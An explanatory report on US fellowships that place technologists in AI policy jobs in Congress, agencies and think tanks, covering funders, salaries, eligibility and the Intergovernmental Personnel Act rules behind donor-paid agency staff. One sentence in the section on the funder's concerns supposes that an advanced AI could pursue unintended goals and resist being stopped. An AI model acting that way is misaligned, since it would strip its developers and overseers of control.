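# Fellowships that place experienced professionals in AI policy jobs

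## What these fellowships are and where they came from

AI policy fellowships are temporary, full-time jobs in US government offices and think tanks, with salaries paid by an outside nonprofit. In early 2026, for example, Kent Keil joined the office of Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota. TechCongress, a nonprofit that recruits technologists for Congress, pays his salary. Keil is a Marine Corps veteran who works on AI strategy and cybersecurity and has a decade of experience, according to TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows*. Evan Straka, one of the 15 other people in his class, joined the office of Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, after ten years designing digital services for financial firms, federal agencies and nonprofits.

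In these fellowships, donors fund a nonprofit, which chooses and pays the fellow. The host office, meaning the congressional office, committee, agency or think tank where the fellow works, decides what the fellow does. A placement usually lasts a year, with a possible second. Much of the disagreement about these programs is over whether the funders really stay out of the work, and whether a government should depend on them for staff at all.

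### The three kinds of host office

Congress passes laws and oversees the agencies that carry them out. A fellow there works either in one member's personal office or on a committee's staff. Personal offices deal with whatever issues reach the member, so their aides tend to cover many subjects. Committees handle bills and hearings within a set subject area, and the majority and minority parties each have their own committee staff.

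Aides in either place mostly produce documents, including memos that summarize an issue and recommend a position, letters, and bill text. They also prepare members for hearings and meetings. TechCongress (2026) spends a good part of its three-week orientation on these tasks, with a workshop on memos and sessions on planning a hearing. Members make the decisions, often based on something an aide wrote. Max Katz, formerly a senior solutions architect at the chipmaker NVIDIA, took a congressional placement in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico. He supported the office's technology and energy work and the Senate AI Caucus, according to Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that then ran his fellowship.

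Executive agencies implement and enforce the law. Their policy staff research and edit documents, brief their superiors, and coordinate with other agencies that have a stake in the same question. In 2021, Open Philanthropy warned its first applicants that, besides expertise, these posts would require them to manage "social and bureaucratic dynamics" within and between offices.

Some agency work is much more technical than anything on Capitol Hill. In 2024 TechCongress recruited people to help agencies carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. TechCongress' *AI Security Fellowship* lists their possible duties, which included preparing threat assessments, informing the design of automated tests of what AI models can do, and advising agencies' chief AI officers. One of these fellows, the computer scientist Kweku Kwegyir-Aggrey, worked on making AI evaluations more precise at the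 federal center that tests AI models. Other agency fellows are not technologists. Jess Rogers, a lawyer specializing in the nonproliferation of weapons, went to the Defense Department's policy office in 2022.

**Think tanks** are private research organizations, such as the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that try to inform policymakers. Junior fellows assist on existing projects, write short pieces and organize events. More experienced fellows can lead research projects, publish reports and brief officials. Think-tank fellows do not work in government, even when a program describes think-tank and government placements together. Ten of the 15 people in the first Open Philanthropy class went to think tanks, three to agencies and two to Congress.

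A fellow in the Horizon Fellowship, the successor to the Open Philanthropy program, can work in two kinds of host office, spending one year at a think tank and the other in Congress or an agency, in either order.

### Mid-career, senior, and what is not a placement

Mid-career fellows have roughly 3 to 12 years of full-time work experience, and senior fellows roughly 10 to 15 or more. The ranges overlap because each program defines the levels differently. Horizon set out the levels for its 2027 class in a call for applicants that appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*. It uses different levels for a second, faster program that sends people to executive offices to work on AI security (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*).

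| Program | Level | Typical experience |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy fellowship, 2022 class | Fellow | "Several years" |
| TechCongress AI Security Fellowship, 2024 | One level, for "mid- to late-career" people | 7 or more years |
| Horizon AI Rapid Response Fellowship, 2026 | Fellow | 2–6 or more years |
| | Senior fellow | 10–15 or more years |
| Horizon Fellowship, 2027 class | Junior fellow | Under 3 years and no PhD |
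| | Fellow | 3 or more years, or a PhD |
| | Senior fellow | 12 or more years, with extensive leadership experience |

Postgraduate study can count toward some of these thresholds, so "experienced" sometimes means experienced in research rather than in a workplace. A new PhD with no other job history can enter Horizon's main program at the same level as an engineer with eight years in industry, and TechCongress let applicants count postgraduate study toward its seven years. Think tanks also commonly use "senior fellow" as a job title for established scholars, which is unrelated to the levels in the table.

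The word "fellowship" also covers programs that don't place people in jobs. Horizon's Career Accelerator is a nine-month online program that gives participants a mentor and career guidance, but no job in a host office. The La Follette School advertised it to students and alumni in *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). Participants in the three-month program described in GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* work on a research project of their choice. Both programs may well lead to a policy job later, but neither puts participants in donor-funded positions on a senator's staff.

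Government hiring also puts people in real jobs, but public money pays for them. The nearest public equivalent is the General Services Administration's Presidential Innovation Fellows program, which brings people from the private sector into agencies for a year. A class of 11 that worked entirely on AI joined in 2024, according to Government Executive's *GSA announces 11 new Presidential Innovation Fellows to focus on AI* (2024). Those fellows had similar backgrounds and terms to TechCongress's agency fellows of the same year, and the two groups differed mainly in who paid for them.

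### From science fellowships to TechCongress

These fellowships follow a model that is much older than AI policy. In 1973, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, began sending scientists to work in Congress, and it later extended its fellowships to federal agencies. Open Philanthropy cited the AAAS fellowships and TechCongress as partial models for its own program. One member of that program's first class, the cognitive scientist Joseph Keller, had been an AAAS fellow at the National Science Foundation.

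TechCongress applied the idea to people from the technology industry. Its founder, Travis Moore, a former congressional staffer, explained in New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress* that he started it because he had needed such help himself. By then Congress had gone two decades without a technology office of its own. The program launched in late 2015 inside the Open Technology Institute of New America, a Washington think tank, according to TechCongress' *About Us*. Its first class had two fellows, John Costello and JC Cannon, on nine-month terms, according to New America's *TechCongress Announces First Class of Congressional Innovation Fellows* (2016). The 2026 class had 16 fellows on one-year terms, and TechCongress has now sent about 130 fellows to Congress.

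TechCongress's agency placements in 2024 were an exception to its usual work. It described them as a stopgap meant to show that agencies needed to hire their own technical experts, and said it would not run the program again.

### Open Philanthropy's fellowship and Horizon

The other large program came out of a hiring problem. In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, was helping to recruit staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a new think tank at Georgetown University. Many applicants knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, so hiring them was risky. He recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He wanted to send the technical applicants somewhere to get policy experience, but found very few programs that would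 take them.

Open Philanthropy, the center's main funder, agreed to try a fellowship. Applications closed in September 2021, and the first class started work in 2022. Ten of its 15 members worked on AI and five on biosecurity (protection against dangerous pathogens, natural or engineered). Their experience varied. Katz had come from NVIDIA and Keller had been a senior director at the American Psychological Association, but four members were junior fellows and several others were still finishing doctorates.

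Later in 2022 the program moved into a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Zwetsloot founded with Joan Gass, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). Zwetsloot says that he ran the project independently, that Open Philanthropy "incubated" it because he had no legal entity at first, and that a separate organization was always the plan. A critical 2023 Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, instead called Horizon a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created". The two descriptions are factually compatible, since Open Philanthropy provided the program's first home and first money, and Zwetsloot ran it throughout. The founding history is not enough to establish how much independence this leaves Horizon.

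### The funder and its concerns

Open Philanthropy is a grantmaking organization that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Under its old name, it divided its grants broadly between global health and wellbeing, which included work on farm animals and scientific research, and "global catastrophic risks", which included pandemics and advanced AI. It filed the first fellowship class under both pandemics and AI.

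The organization has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do the most good with limited money or time. Some members give to cheap health programs in poor countries, and some work on the treatment of farm animals. Others focus on reducing the chance of disasters that could kill a large part of humanity, even if any one of them is unlikely.

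Catastrophic risk from AI, one of those possible disasters, is the chance that advanced AI systems cause or enable harm on the scale of mass death or even human extinction. For example, people could use an AI system to develop a biological weapon, which is partly why AI and biosecurity so often appear together in these programs. A highly capable system could also pursue goals that its developers did not intend, and they could be unable to stop it.

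Experts disagree about how likely these dangers are and how much attention legislators should give them. In May 2023 some leading figures at AI companies signed a public letter warning of a "risk of extinction from AI". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that year that the focus on such dangers would distract lawmakers from harms that existing systems already cause, such as bias and the loss of privacy. The fellowships attracted press scrutiny because a funder's views on this question could matter a good deal if they influence the fellows it pays for.

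### The late arrival of senior fellows

These programs mostly began with people early or midway through their careers. TechCongress still describes its congressional fellows as "early and mid-career technologists". According to AI Now Institute, TechCongress has also run a senior version, through which a former National Security Agency analyst advised Senator Peter Welch of Vermont. In *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, Horizon advertised only "entry-level and mid-career roles" for its 2025 class.

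Horizon first introduced separate senior levels in the summer of 2026. The AI Rapid Response Fellowship opened with a senior track, with applications due in July, and the main fellowship added a senior level to its call for the 2027 class. That class will start work around the summer of 2027. Horizon's results so far therefore come mostly from people earlier in their careers, and are weak evidence about what someone with 15 years of experience would do in the same office.

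## How the programs recruit, pay and place experienced people

Staff at the nonprofit Horizon Fellowship first choose the fellows, and then congressional offices, agencies and think tanks decide which of them to take. TechCongress, also a nonprofit, works in the same order. An engineer who applied to Horizon by its deadline of August 30, 2026 can expect to start work in Washington about a year later if selected and placed.

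### Horizon's 2027 cycle

Horizon starts recruiting before people apply. Horizon and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains conservative policy staff, arranged a three-day workshop in Washington for August 21 to 23, 2026, according to Harvard University's *2026 AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026). The workshop was for people still deciding whether to go into AI policy and was to include meetings with practitioners from the administration, Congress and think tanks. It ended a week before fellowship applications closed. People can also start with Horizon's online Career Accelerator, which the La Follette School recommends to groups including mid-career professionals who need money and contacts during a career change of 3 to 12 months.

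Applicants to Horizon's fellowship apply to one of three tracks (executive branch, Congress or think tanks). They answer written questions, attend interviews, supply references and take a short paid work test, a sample of the job's tasks. They need to know a technology well, whether from a job, research, coursework or serious independent study, but they do not need policy experience. Horizon has taken historians, lawyers and doctors as well as engineers and data scientists, according to the call for applications that Binghamton University reposted. Horizon planned to make most of its offers for the 2027 class by the end of November 2026.

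Training then runs from January to March 2027, remotely and part-time so that fellows can keep their current jobs. It lasts ten weeks, according to Rutgers University. Fellows learn how the federal government works and practice writing memos and analyzing policy. At the end they spend a weekend in Washington meeting dozens of people who work on emerging technology, both to learn and to prepare for the job hunt that follows.

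Matching takes up April and May. Fellows decide which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Most get more than one offer, and nearly all find a host. Horizon's introductions could steer fellows toward some offices over others, since newcomers to Washington have few contacts of their own.

After accepting an offer, a fellow agrees on a start date with the host office, usually in the summer and no later than August 2027. Horizon pays the salary only from that date, so fellows need another income through the winter and spring. The host office supervises and directs the work. Fellows and senior fellows serve 12 months, with a possible second term. Junior fellows serve six months and can work only at think tanks.

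### Pay and eligibility at Horizon

Horizon's base salaries for the 2027 class are $78,000 a year for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and $190,000 or more for senior fellows. Everyone also gets $17,000 toward benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington.

Opportunity Desk listed lower pay for the 2026 class, at $113,000 for fellows and $75,000 for junior fellows, with $15,000 for health care. Pay has therefore risen 15% in a year for fellows and 4% for junior fellows. Counting the new senior level, most of the improvement has gone to experienced people, who usually have higher salaries to give up.

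Horizon expects its senior fellows to take roles with more responsibility, such as leading a stream of work or advising senior decision-makers. It can guarantee the salary but has less control over the role, because the host office directs the work. The office is entitled to give a senior fellow routine tasks, such as answering constituent letters, so it would help senior applicants to agree on their duties with the office before accepting.

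Horizon requires fellows to have the right to work in the US and to live in or near Washington during the placement, according to Rutgers University. In the 2026 cycle, it accepted applications from permanent residents but did not sponsor work visas. It also warned noncitizens that they might be ineligible for placements requiring a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information. This probably limits noncitizens most in defense and intelligence offices, where much of the work is classified.

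### The AI Rapid Response Fellowship

In July 2026 Horizon opened a separate program for people who could start almost immediately, instead of after a year's wait. Ogar published the call on July 3, and applications closed on July 22. Horizon's reason was that the newest AI models had made the security risks much more obvious, and federal offices were short of staff who understood AI and cybersecurity.

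The Rapid Response Fellowship places people only in the executive branch. Fellows work full-time for one year, according to fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026). Horizon wanted people who could be useful "from day one" and encouraged former government employees to apply. Relevant backgrounds included building or testing AI systems, cybersecurity, intelligence analysis, biosecurity and policy toward China. Some fellows would be deeply technical, and others would mainly know policy. A few could work remotely or from their agency's office in another city, such as San Francisco.

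Applicants had to be US citizens. Horizon preferred people with a current or past security clearance, because several of the likely host offices require one and people who have held one before can start much sooner. People without one could still apply. Horizon selected fellows through interviews, a short work test and reference checks in the weeks after the deadline.

The pay is much higher than in the main program. Fellows, who typically have two to six or more years of experience, get $170,000 to $200,000 or more. Senior fellows, with 10 to 15 years or more, start at $250,000. Both also get a stipend for benefits. Horizon seems to be paying for readiness more than for seniority, since it offers someone with three years in AI security at least $40,000 more than it offers a lawyer with ten years' experience who is new to policy.

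TechCongress had tried something similar with its one-time agency placements in 2024. It offered a stipend of $190,000 for 12 months, according to WISP's *The AI Safety Fellowship*, and named the Departments of Commerce, State, Homeland Security and Energy as possible hosts. Fellows could start only after a federal background check, which more donor money cannot speed up. TechCongress had hoped that agencies would then hire their own experts, but two years later Horizon was recruiting people to fill what looks like the same gap.

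Horizon did not name host offices for the Rapid Response fellows in its call, and it is unclear whether any fellows had started work by early December 2026.

### How the salaries compare with federal pay

Most professional staff in federal agencies are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades of ten steps each. Pay varies by region, but the law caps it everywhere at the rate for Level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate scale for top officials. That rate is $197,200 in 2026. In the Dallas area, the top three steps of grade 15 all reach the cap, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026).

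The Senior Executive Service ranks above the General Schedule and consists mostly of career managers just below the political appointees. Its members can earn between $151,661 and $228,000, according to the Office of Personnel Management's (OPM) *Salary Table No. 2026-ES* (2026). The maximum is $209,600 at agencies without a certified system for appraising executives. Cabinet secretaries are on Level I of the Executive Schedule, which pays $253,100, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026).

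| Position | Annual base pay |
|---|---|
| Horizon fellow, 2027 class | $130,000 |
| Horizon senior fellow, 2027 class | $190,000 or more |
| General Schedule, maximum | $197,200 |
| Rapid Response fellow | $170,000–$200,000 or more |
| Senior Executive Service, maximum | $228,000 |
| Rapid Response senior fellow | From $250,000 |
| Cabinet secretary, official rate | $253,100 |

A senior fellow in the Rapid Response program starts at $22,000 more than the most a member of the Senior Executive Service can earn, and about $3,000 less than a cabinet secretary. The actual gap with a cabinet secretary may be smaller, because Congress froze the pay that some senior political appointees receive, at least through January 30, 2026. Many of these fellows will earn more than the officials who supervise them.

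These figures leave out federal employees' pensions, subsidized health insurance and much better job security. A fellow has a one-year contract and a stipend toward benefits. Still, the pay ceiling would stop the government from offering $250,000 on either of its ordinary scales, but not $130,000, which falls in the middle of grade 13 in Dallas, two grades below the top. If agencies struggle to hire the sort of person who becomes a mid-career Horizon fellow, the pay ceiling can't be the main reason.

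### TechCongress

TechCongress uses "senior" differently from Horizon. Its Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship is its mid-career program and requires eight years of experience. Graduate study and full-time military service count, so someone with a six-year PhD and two years in industry qualifies. The early-career program takes people with two to six years. Applicants with seven years can apply to both, and TechCongress decides which one fits.

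Applicants to TechCongress write one essay on their qualifications, another on their motivation, and a memo on a technology policy question. They also send a résumé without their name, photograph or LinkedIn address, because the first round of review is anonymous. Those who pass have a 20-minute interview and then a 45-minute one, followed by reference checks. The process takes eight to ten weeks, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*. Applicants may use AI, though TechCongress points out that other applicants have access to the same models. TechCongress also pays $500 to anyone who nominates a successful candidate from an underrepresented community.

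Fellows need a fair amount of technical knowledge but no computer science degree. TechCongress has recently broadened its definition of a technologist to include a few people from fields such as climate, energy and the management of government services. Fellows must be US citizens or eligible for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, the program for people brought to the country illegally as children. They don't need a security clearance, although some committees that handle classified material are reluctant to host a fellow.

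The mid-career stipend was $96,750 for a full year in 2026, according to TechCongress' *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. For 2027 it is $100,600, according to America's Future's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellow* (2026). TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* lists $6,500 a month for early-career fellows, a rate of $78,000 a year. They serve from January to October, so they receive $65,000 unless they extend. TechCongress also provides up to $425 a month toward health insurance, several payments of up to $2,000 for moving, first-month housing and travel, and $500 for work clothes.

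Horizon also places people in Congress, and its fellows earn more. In 2027, two engineers with eight years' experience could do much the same job in the Senate, with one earning $130,000 through Horizon and the other $100,600.

TechCongress fellows arrive in Washington without a placement and start looking for one after three weeks of orientation. In 2026 the search began on January 29 with an event on Capitol Hill where congressional staff met the fellows, and it continued through February and March. TechCongress arranges interviews with offices that have asked for a fellow and uses its contacts to reach others. The fellow and the office make the final decision together.

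Party balance limits that choice. For 2026, TechCongress aimed to recruit up to 20 fellows, ten for Democratic offices and ten for Republican ones, but ended up with 16. Daniel Reichert, who had designed cryptographic systems at LinkedIn, joined the office of Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. Hope Mango, a former Army officer and weapons analyst, joined the Republican majority staff of the House Select Committee on China. Yalini Prabhakaran, who had led responsible AI work at GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing platform, joined the Democratic minority staff of the House Judiciary Committee.

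A fellow reports to a senior staffer in the office, such as the legislative director or the staff director of a committee. TechCongress also asks fellows to write and speak occasionally about their experience and to represent the organization at events. Before starting, fellows sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest, which also covers the finances of their partners and dependents.

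### AAAS and other scientific societies

The AAAS fellowships are much larger and older, with about 4,000 current and former fellows, and have stricter formal requirements. Applicants need US citizenship and either a doctorate in a science or a master's degree in engineering, according to the University of Chicago. This rules out most lawyers. It also rules out a security specialist with 20 years of experience defending networks but no degree, who could apply to Horizon or TechCongress.

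AAAS fellows serve for a year in any of the three branches of the federal government, including the courts, where neither Horizon nor TechCongress places anyone. Grantable's *Science & Technology Policy Fellowship Grant*, a listing in a grants database, puts the stipend at $99,000 to $129,000. According to AAAS's *Expectations of STPF Staff*, the organization's staff work with host offices to run the application, selection and placement, then monitor and evaluate the assignments.

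Other scientific societies also pay for congressional fellows. The American Physical Society offered $88,992 for the year from September 2026, plus help with moving and health insurance, according to the University of Illinois' *Now Open*. That amount is less than TechCongress pays mid-career fellows and slightly more than two-thirds of Horizon's rate. Applicants had to be members of the society and have either a PhD in physics or a related field, or a master's degree and three years of relevant work.

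None of these science programs is mainly about AI, but AAAS has been giving it more attention. For 2026–27 it added a group of fellows who work on AI in Congress, according to Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025). Technology companies have funded earlier AAAS fellows who did similar work. AAAS also began placing scientists outside government, in nonprofits, think tanks and private companies.

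### Research fellowships at think tanks

Some of the most experienced people in these programs are not placed in government offices. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, runs a three-month fellowship for people who want to move into AI policy. Ten of its 28 fellows in 2026 were senior fellows. One of them, Yvette Bourcicot, had been the second-ranking official in the Army's office for personnel and reserve affairs, where she led teams making policy for 1.4 million soldiers and civilians, according to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. The other senior fellows included a Marine Corps pilot, an official at the British government's AI Security Institute, and a former senior official of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The 18 other fellows included a student in his second year of college.

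IAPS paid senior fellows $22,000 and other fellows $15,000 for three months, and let them work remotely or in Washington, according to Rutgers University. Each fellow worked with an expert on a research project. The fellows spent the first two weeks together in Washington, and a coordinator then coached each of them weekly, according to Opportunities for Africans.

The think tank GovAI has a similar program in Washington but pays everyone the same. Each fellow in its next class will get $21,000 for January 18 to April 9, 2027. Applicants first send a written application and take a 20-minute automated test of abstract reasoning. Some then get a paid work test, and the last stage is an interview with reference checks, according to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*. GovAI sets no minimum experience and welcomes promising undergraduates as well as professionals moving from related fields.

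Research fellows and government fellows do quite different daily work. A GovAI fellow spends two weeks exploring the field and then chooses a question with a supervisor's advice. The fellow might produce a report, a journal article or an opinion piece, which they can show to future employers. In a Senate office, the legislative director might ask a fellow on Monday for a memo that the senator needs at a hearing on Wednesday, and few people outside the office will read it. The Senate fellow has much less freedom but works much closer to the people making decisions, whereas the researcher still has to get someone in government to pay attention.

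Research fellowships still suit some people better. They last three months, so a senior professional can try AI policy without giving up a year of salary. GovAI can sometimes arrange a part-time version for people who already work in a government office or a Washington think tank. IAPS can also take foreign officials, who probably could not work for a US senator while employed by another government.

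A Horizon fellow at a think tank works under a third arrangement. The fellow fills a full-time post for a year, and the think tank directs the work, as an agency or congressional office would. Horizon pays the fellow the same salary it would pay a fellow at the Commerce Department.

### Training people who are already in post

All the programs so far take people who know a subject and move them closer to government. A program could also teach government staff about AI. They already have the job, the contacts and, where necessary, the security clearance.

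The Foundation for American Innovation runs an eight-week fellowship for conservatives that takes two or three hours in a typical week. Fellows attend lunch or evening sessions on subjects such as energy, export controls and the effects of AI on work. They also attend a weekend retreat and write a short policy memo or complete a similar project with a mentor's help. They don't need a technical background. The foundation recently renamed the program, previously the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, for the class that starts in winter 2027, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*.

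More than half of the 38 fellows and alumni in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* have federal jobs, most of them in Congress. They include the general counsel of the Senate Commerce Committee, a senior counselor in the Executive Office of the President and the legislative director for Representative Laurel Lee of Florida. Two others have the title of AI fellow or AI policy fellow in congressional offices, so one person can go through both kinds of program.

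GovAI runs a nonpartisan evening course for staff in Congress, executive agencies and think tanks. It takes about five hours a week for 12 weeks. GovAI says participants must attend at least nine sessions, write a memo or opinion piece and pass an oral exam to list the course on a résumé. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve the federal government, runs an AI course for more senior officials, including federal employees in grade 15, members of the Senior Executive Service and senior state and local officials.

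This approach is far cheaper per person, and the office keeps what an official learns for as long as the official stays. But a lawyer won't learn enough from it to judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability is any good. Two hours a week is enough to learn which questions to ask, but the office still needs someone who has built or tested such systems to answer them.

The ethics rules also look odd when small benefits are compared with fellows' salaries. The Foundation for American Innovation offers a $1,500 stipend and tells government employees to check with their ethics office before accepting it. GovAI tells participants to do the same before accepting dinner, which it tries to keep to $20 a person. Yet a fellow working alongside these employees may receive a six-figure salary from a nonprofit, under separate legal rules for outside pay.

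### The programs side by side

The pay below is per year unless the table gives a total, and leaves out benefits and allowances.

| Program | Experience required | Pay | Host offices | Length | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, junior fellow (2027) | Under 3 years and no PhD | $78,000 | Think tanks | 6 months | Donor-funded nonprofit |
| Horizon, fellow (2027) | 3 or more years, or a PhD | $130,000 | Agencies, Congress, think tanks | 12 months, possible second term | Donor-funded nonprofit |
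| Horizon, senior fellow (2027) | 12 or more years, with leadership | $190,000 or more | Agencies, Congress, think tanks | 12 months, possible second term | Donor-funded nonprofit |
| AI Rapid Response, fellow (2026) | 2–6 or more years | $170,000–$200,000 or more | Executive branch | 1 year | Donor-funded nonprofit |
| AI Rapid Response, senior fellow (2026) | 10–15 or more years | From $250,000 | Executive branch | 1 year | Donor-funded nonprofit |
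| TechCongress, early-career (2027) | 2–6 years | $78,000 | Congress | 10 months | Donor-funded nonprofit |
| TechCongress, mid-career (2027) | 8 or more years | $100,600 | Congress | 12 months | Donor-funded nonprofit |
| AAAS | Science doctorate or engineering master's | $99,000–$129,000 | All three branches, some outside government | 1 year | Scientific society; companies for some AI fellows |
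| American Physical Society (2026–27) | PhD, or master's and 3 years | $88,992 | Congress | 1 year | Scientific society |
| IAPS (2026) | Ranges from students to senior officials | $15,000 or $22,000 in total | None; research fellowship | 3 months | Think tank |
| GovAI, Washington fellowship (2027) | No minimum | $21,000 in total | None; research fellowship | 3 months | Think tank |
| Foundation for American Innovation (2027) | No minimum; mostly policy professionals | Up to $1,500 in total | None; participants keep their jobs | 8 weeks, part-time | Think tank |
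| GovAI, evening course (2026) | Current government or think-tank staff | None | None; participants keep their jobs | 12 weeks, part-time | Think tank |

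## The law that lets outside bodies pay people working in government

Federal law generally bars people who work for an executive agency from taking a salary for that work from anyone except the government. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) allows nonprofits to pay some agency fellows, because it lets people join a federal agency temporarily while they remain employed by an outside body. Fellows in House and Senate offices work under separate rules, although some press accounts treat the act as covering them too.

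### From helping states to staffing agencies

Congress passed the IPA mainly to help state and local governments. They were growing fast and running many new federally funded programs, and Congress worried that they lacked trained staff. The act offered them grants and training, and let federal agencies lend them employees. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024) describes how federal staff on loan advised mayors, trained legislators and ran summer camps. Wyoming held an IPA Day in 1974 to honor the program.

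After 1975, most assignments under the act brought people into federal agencies. By the late 1980s, nearly nine in ten of these people were academics. Congress opened the assignments to some nonprofits in 1978, which is the change that matters most for today's fellowships. In 1981 it ended the grants but kept the assignments.

### Who qualifies, for how long, and who pays

The rules on assignments are now in Title 5 of the U.S. Code. State, local and tribal governments qualify, as do universities, associations of public officials, and federally funded research centers. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its principal functions is offering "professional advisory, research, educational, or development services" to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. Companies don't qualify, so an AI developer can't lend an engineer to an agency under this act. It could fund a nonprofit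 that does, because the definition doesn't restrict the sources of a nonprofit's funding.

An assignment can last two years, and the head of the agency can extend it by up to two more.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows two kinds of assignment. In an appointment, the agency hires the person for the agreed period, on federal pay. In a detail, the person stays on the outside employer's payroll, and the agency reimburses all, some or none of the cost. Congress wrote these terms for state employees, and the U.S. Code's *Assignments to and from States* extends them to people from universities and nonprofits. Most people who join agencies under the act are on details, according to Cui and colleagues.

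A detail without reimbursement most closely resembles a donor-funded fellowship. The agency pays no salary, and the outside employer's pay scale applies instead of the federal one. This might also let agencies bring in foreign experts. Congress restricts agencies from paying most noncitizens, but Cui and colleagues argue that the restriction wouldn't apply where the agency pays nothing. They knew of no agency that had tried this.

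People on details must follow most of the ethics laws that bind federal employees, including those on financial conflicts, lobbying after they leave, confidential information and political contributions. Section 209 of the criminal code, the ban on outside salaries, also applies to them. But the Office of Government Ethics, which interprets these laws for the executive branch, has explained that pay under an IPA agreement doesn't break the ban because the act specifically provides for it. A top-up from a third party would presumably still break it.

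### One assignment from start to finish

Suppose the Commerce Department wants a specialist from a nonprofit to test whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The department must first decide whether the nonprofit qualifies. OPM made these decisions until 1996, when it left them to each agency.

The specialist must also have worked for the nonprofit for at least 90 days in a career position. A professor on leave can meet this condition much more easily than someone a nonprofit hires only to place in an agency, who may need another route in. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flexible Hiring Resources for Federal Managers* (2023) lists one, Schedule A(r), which lets an agency appoint fellows without the usual competitive hiring process.

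The department, the nonprofit and the specialist then approve a written agreement that sets out the duties, names an immediate supervisor and divides the cost. Some agencies require approval from a very senior official. At the Justice Department, the Deputy Attorney General has to approve every assignment.

From then on the specialist reports to the supervisor at Commerce, and the nonprofit keeps paying the salary. If the agreement provides for it, the nonprofit bills the department for a share. After two years, the department can extend the assignment or let it end.

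Either the department or the nonprofit can end the assignment at any time, ideally with 30 days' notice. It also ends automatically if the specialist resigns from the nonprofit or the nonprofit fires them. The nonprofit doesn't supervise the work, but its power to withdraw the specialist gives it some leverage, even if it never uses that power.

The regulations behind these steps, in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), were still in place in June 2026.

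### How agencies use the act

Cui and colleagues used budget documents, agency manuals, audits, released government records and interviews with current and former officials to work out how agencies use the act. They found that people on IPA assignments filled 12.3% of full-time-equivalent posts at the National Science Foundation in 2022. In 1989 the foundation had only 58 people on such assignments.

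The figure comes from the foundation's budget requests, so it is probably reliable, but the foundation is unusual. The Environmental Protection Agency had 18 people on assignment over the three years to May 2019. The foundation also brings in researchers so it can keep up with their fields, so its heavy use of the act is weak evidence about donor-funded policy fellows. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is a closer comparison. It listed 32 assignments between January 2021 and August 2022, 18 of them filled by people from outside universities.

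Cui and colleagues divide the assignments into three uses:

- **Staffing** means filling ordinary posts, such as the foundation's program officers.
- **Leadership** means filling senior posts, often while a new administration waits for the Senate to confirm its nominees. The national AI director under President Biden was on an IPA assignment.
- **Projects** are specific tasks, often part-time, such as research on tax data at the Internal Revenue Service.

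Most AI fellows in agencies would count as staffing, though a senior fellow's work could be closer to leadership. The authors favor the practice overall, and many of their interviewees had used it, so their paper is more reliable on the law than on whether the people on assignment do good work.

### Why leading is legally harder than advising

A technical adviser recommends something and a federal official decides. Few legal problems arise as long as the official can overrule the advice.

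The White House budget office reserves "inherently governmental" functions for federal employees. These include deciding agency policy, choosing who gets grants and directing federal staff. Cui and colleagues argue that this limit was meant for contractors and doesn't apply to people on IPA assignments, who must follow federal ethics laws and have different financial incentives from contractors. The Defense Department's inspector general took the opposite view in the 1990s.

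Agencies also disagree about whether someone on a detail can supervise federal employees. The Department of Health and Human Services lets them run a project but not make decisions that affect an employee, while the US Geological Survey lets them supervise. A Horizon senior fellow could therefore be allowed to lead much more at one agency than at another.

A more serious problem is the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which controls who may appoint "officers of the United States". The president appoints the most senior officers with the Senate's consent. Congress can let department heads appoint the rest, known as inferior officers. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court used two tests to tell an officer from an ordinary employee:

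1. The person holds a continuing position established by law.
2. The person exercises significant authority under federal law.

Advisers usually fail the first test, because their position lasts only as long as the IPA agreement. Someone who fills an existing senior post and makes binding decisions could meet both tests. In 2021 Pamela Karlan, a Stanford law professor on an IPA assignment, temporarily led the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. An assignee in her post was the top official from the department's headquarters on at least one lawsuit. Regulations still reserved some prosecution decisions for a Senate-confirmed official.

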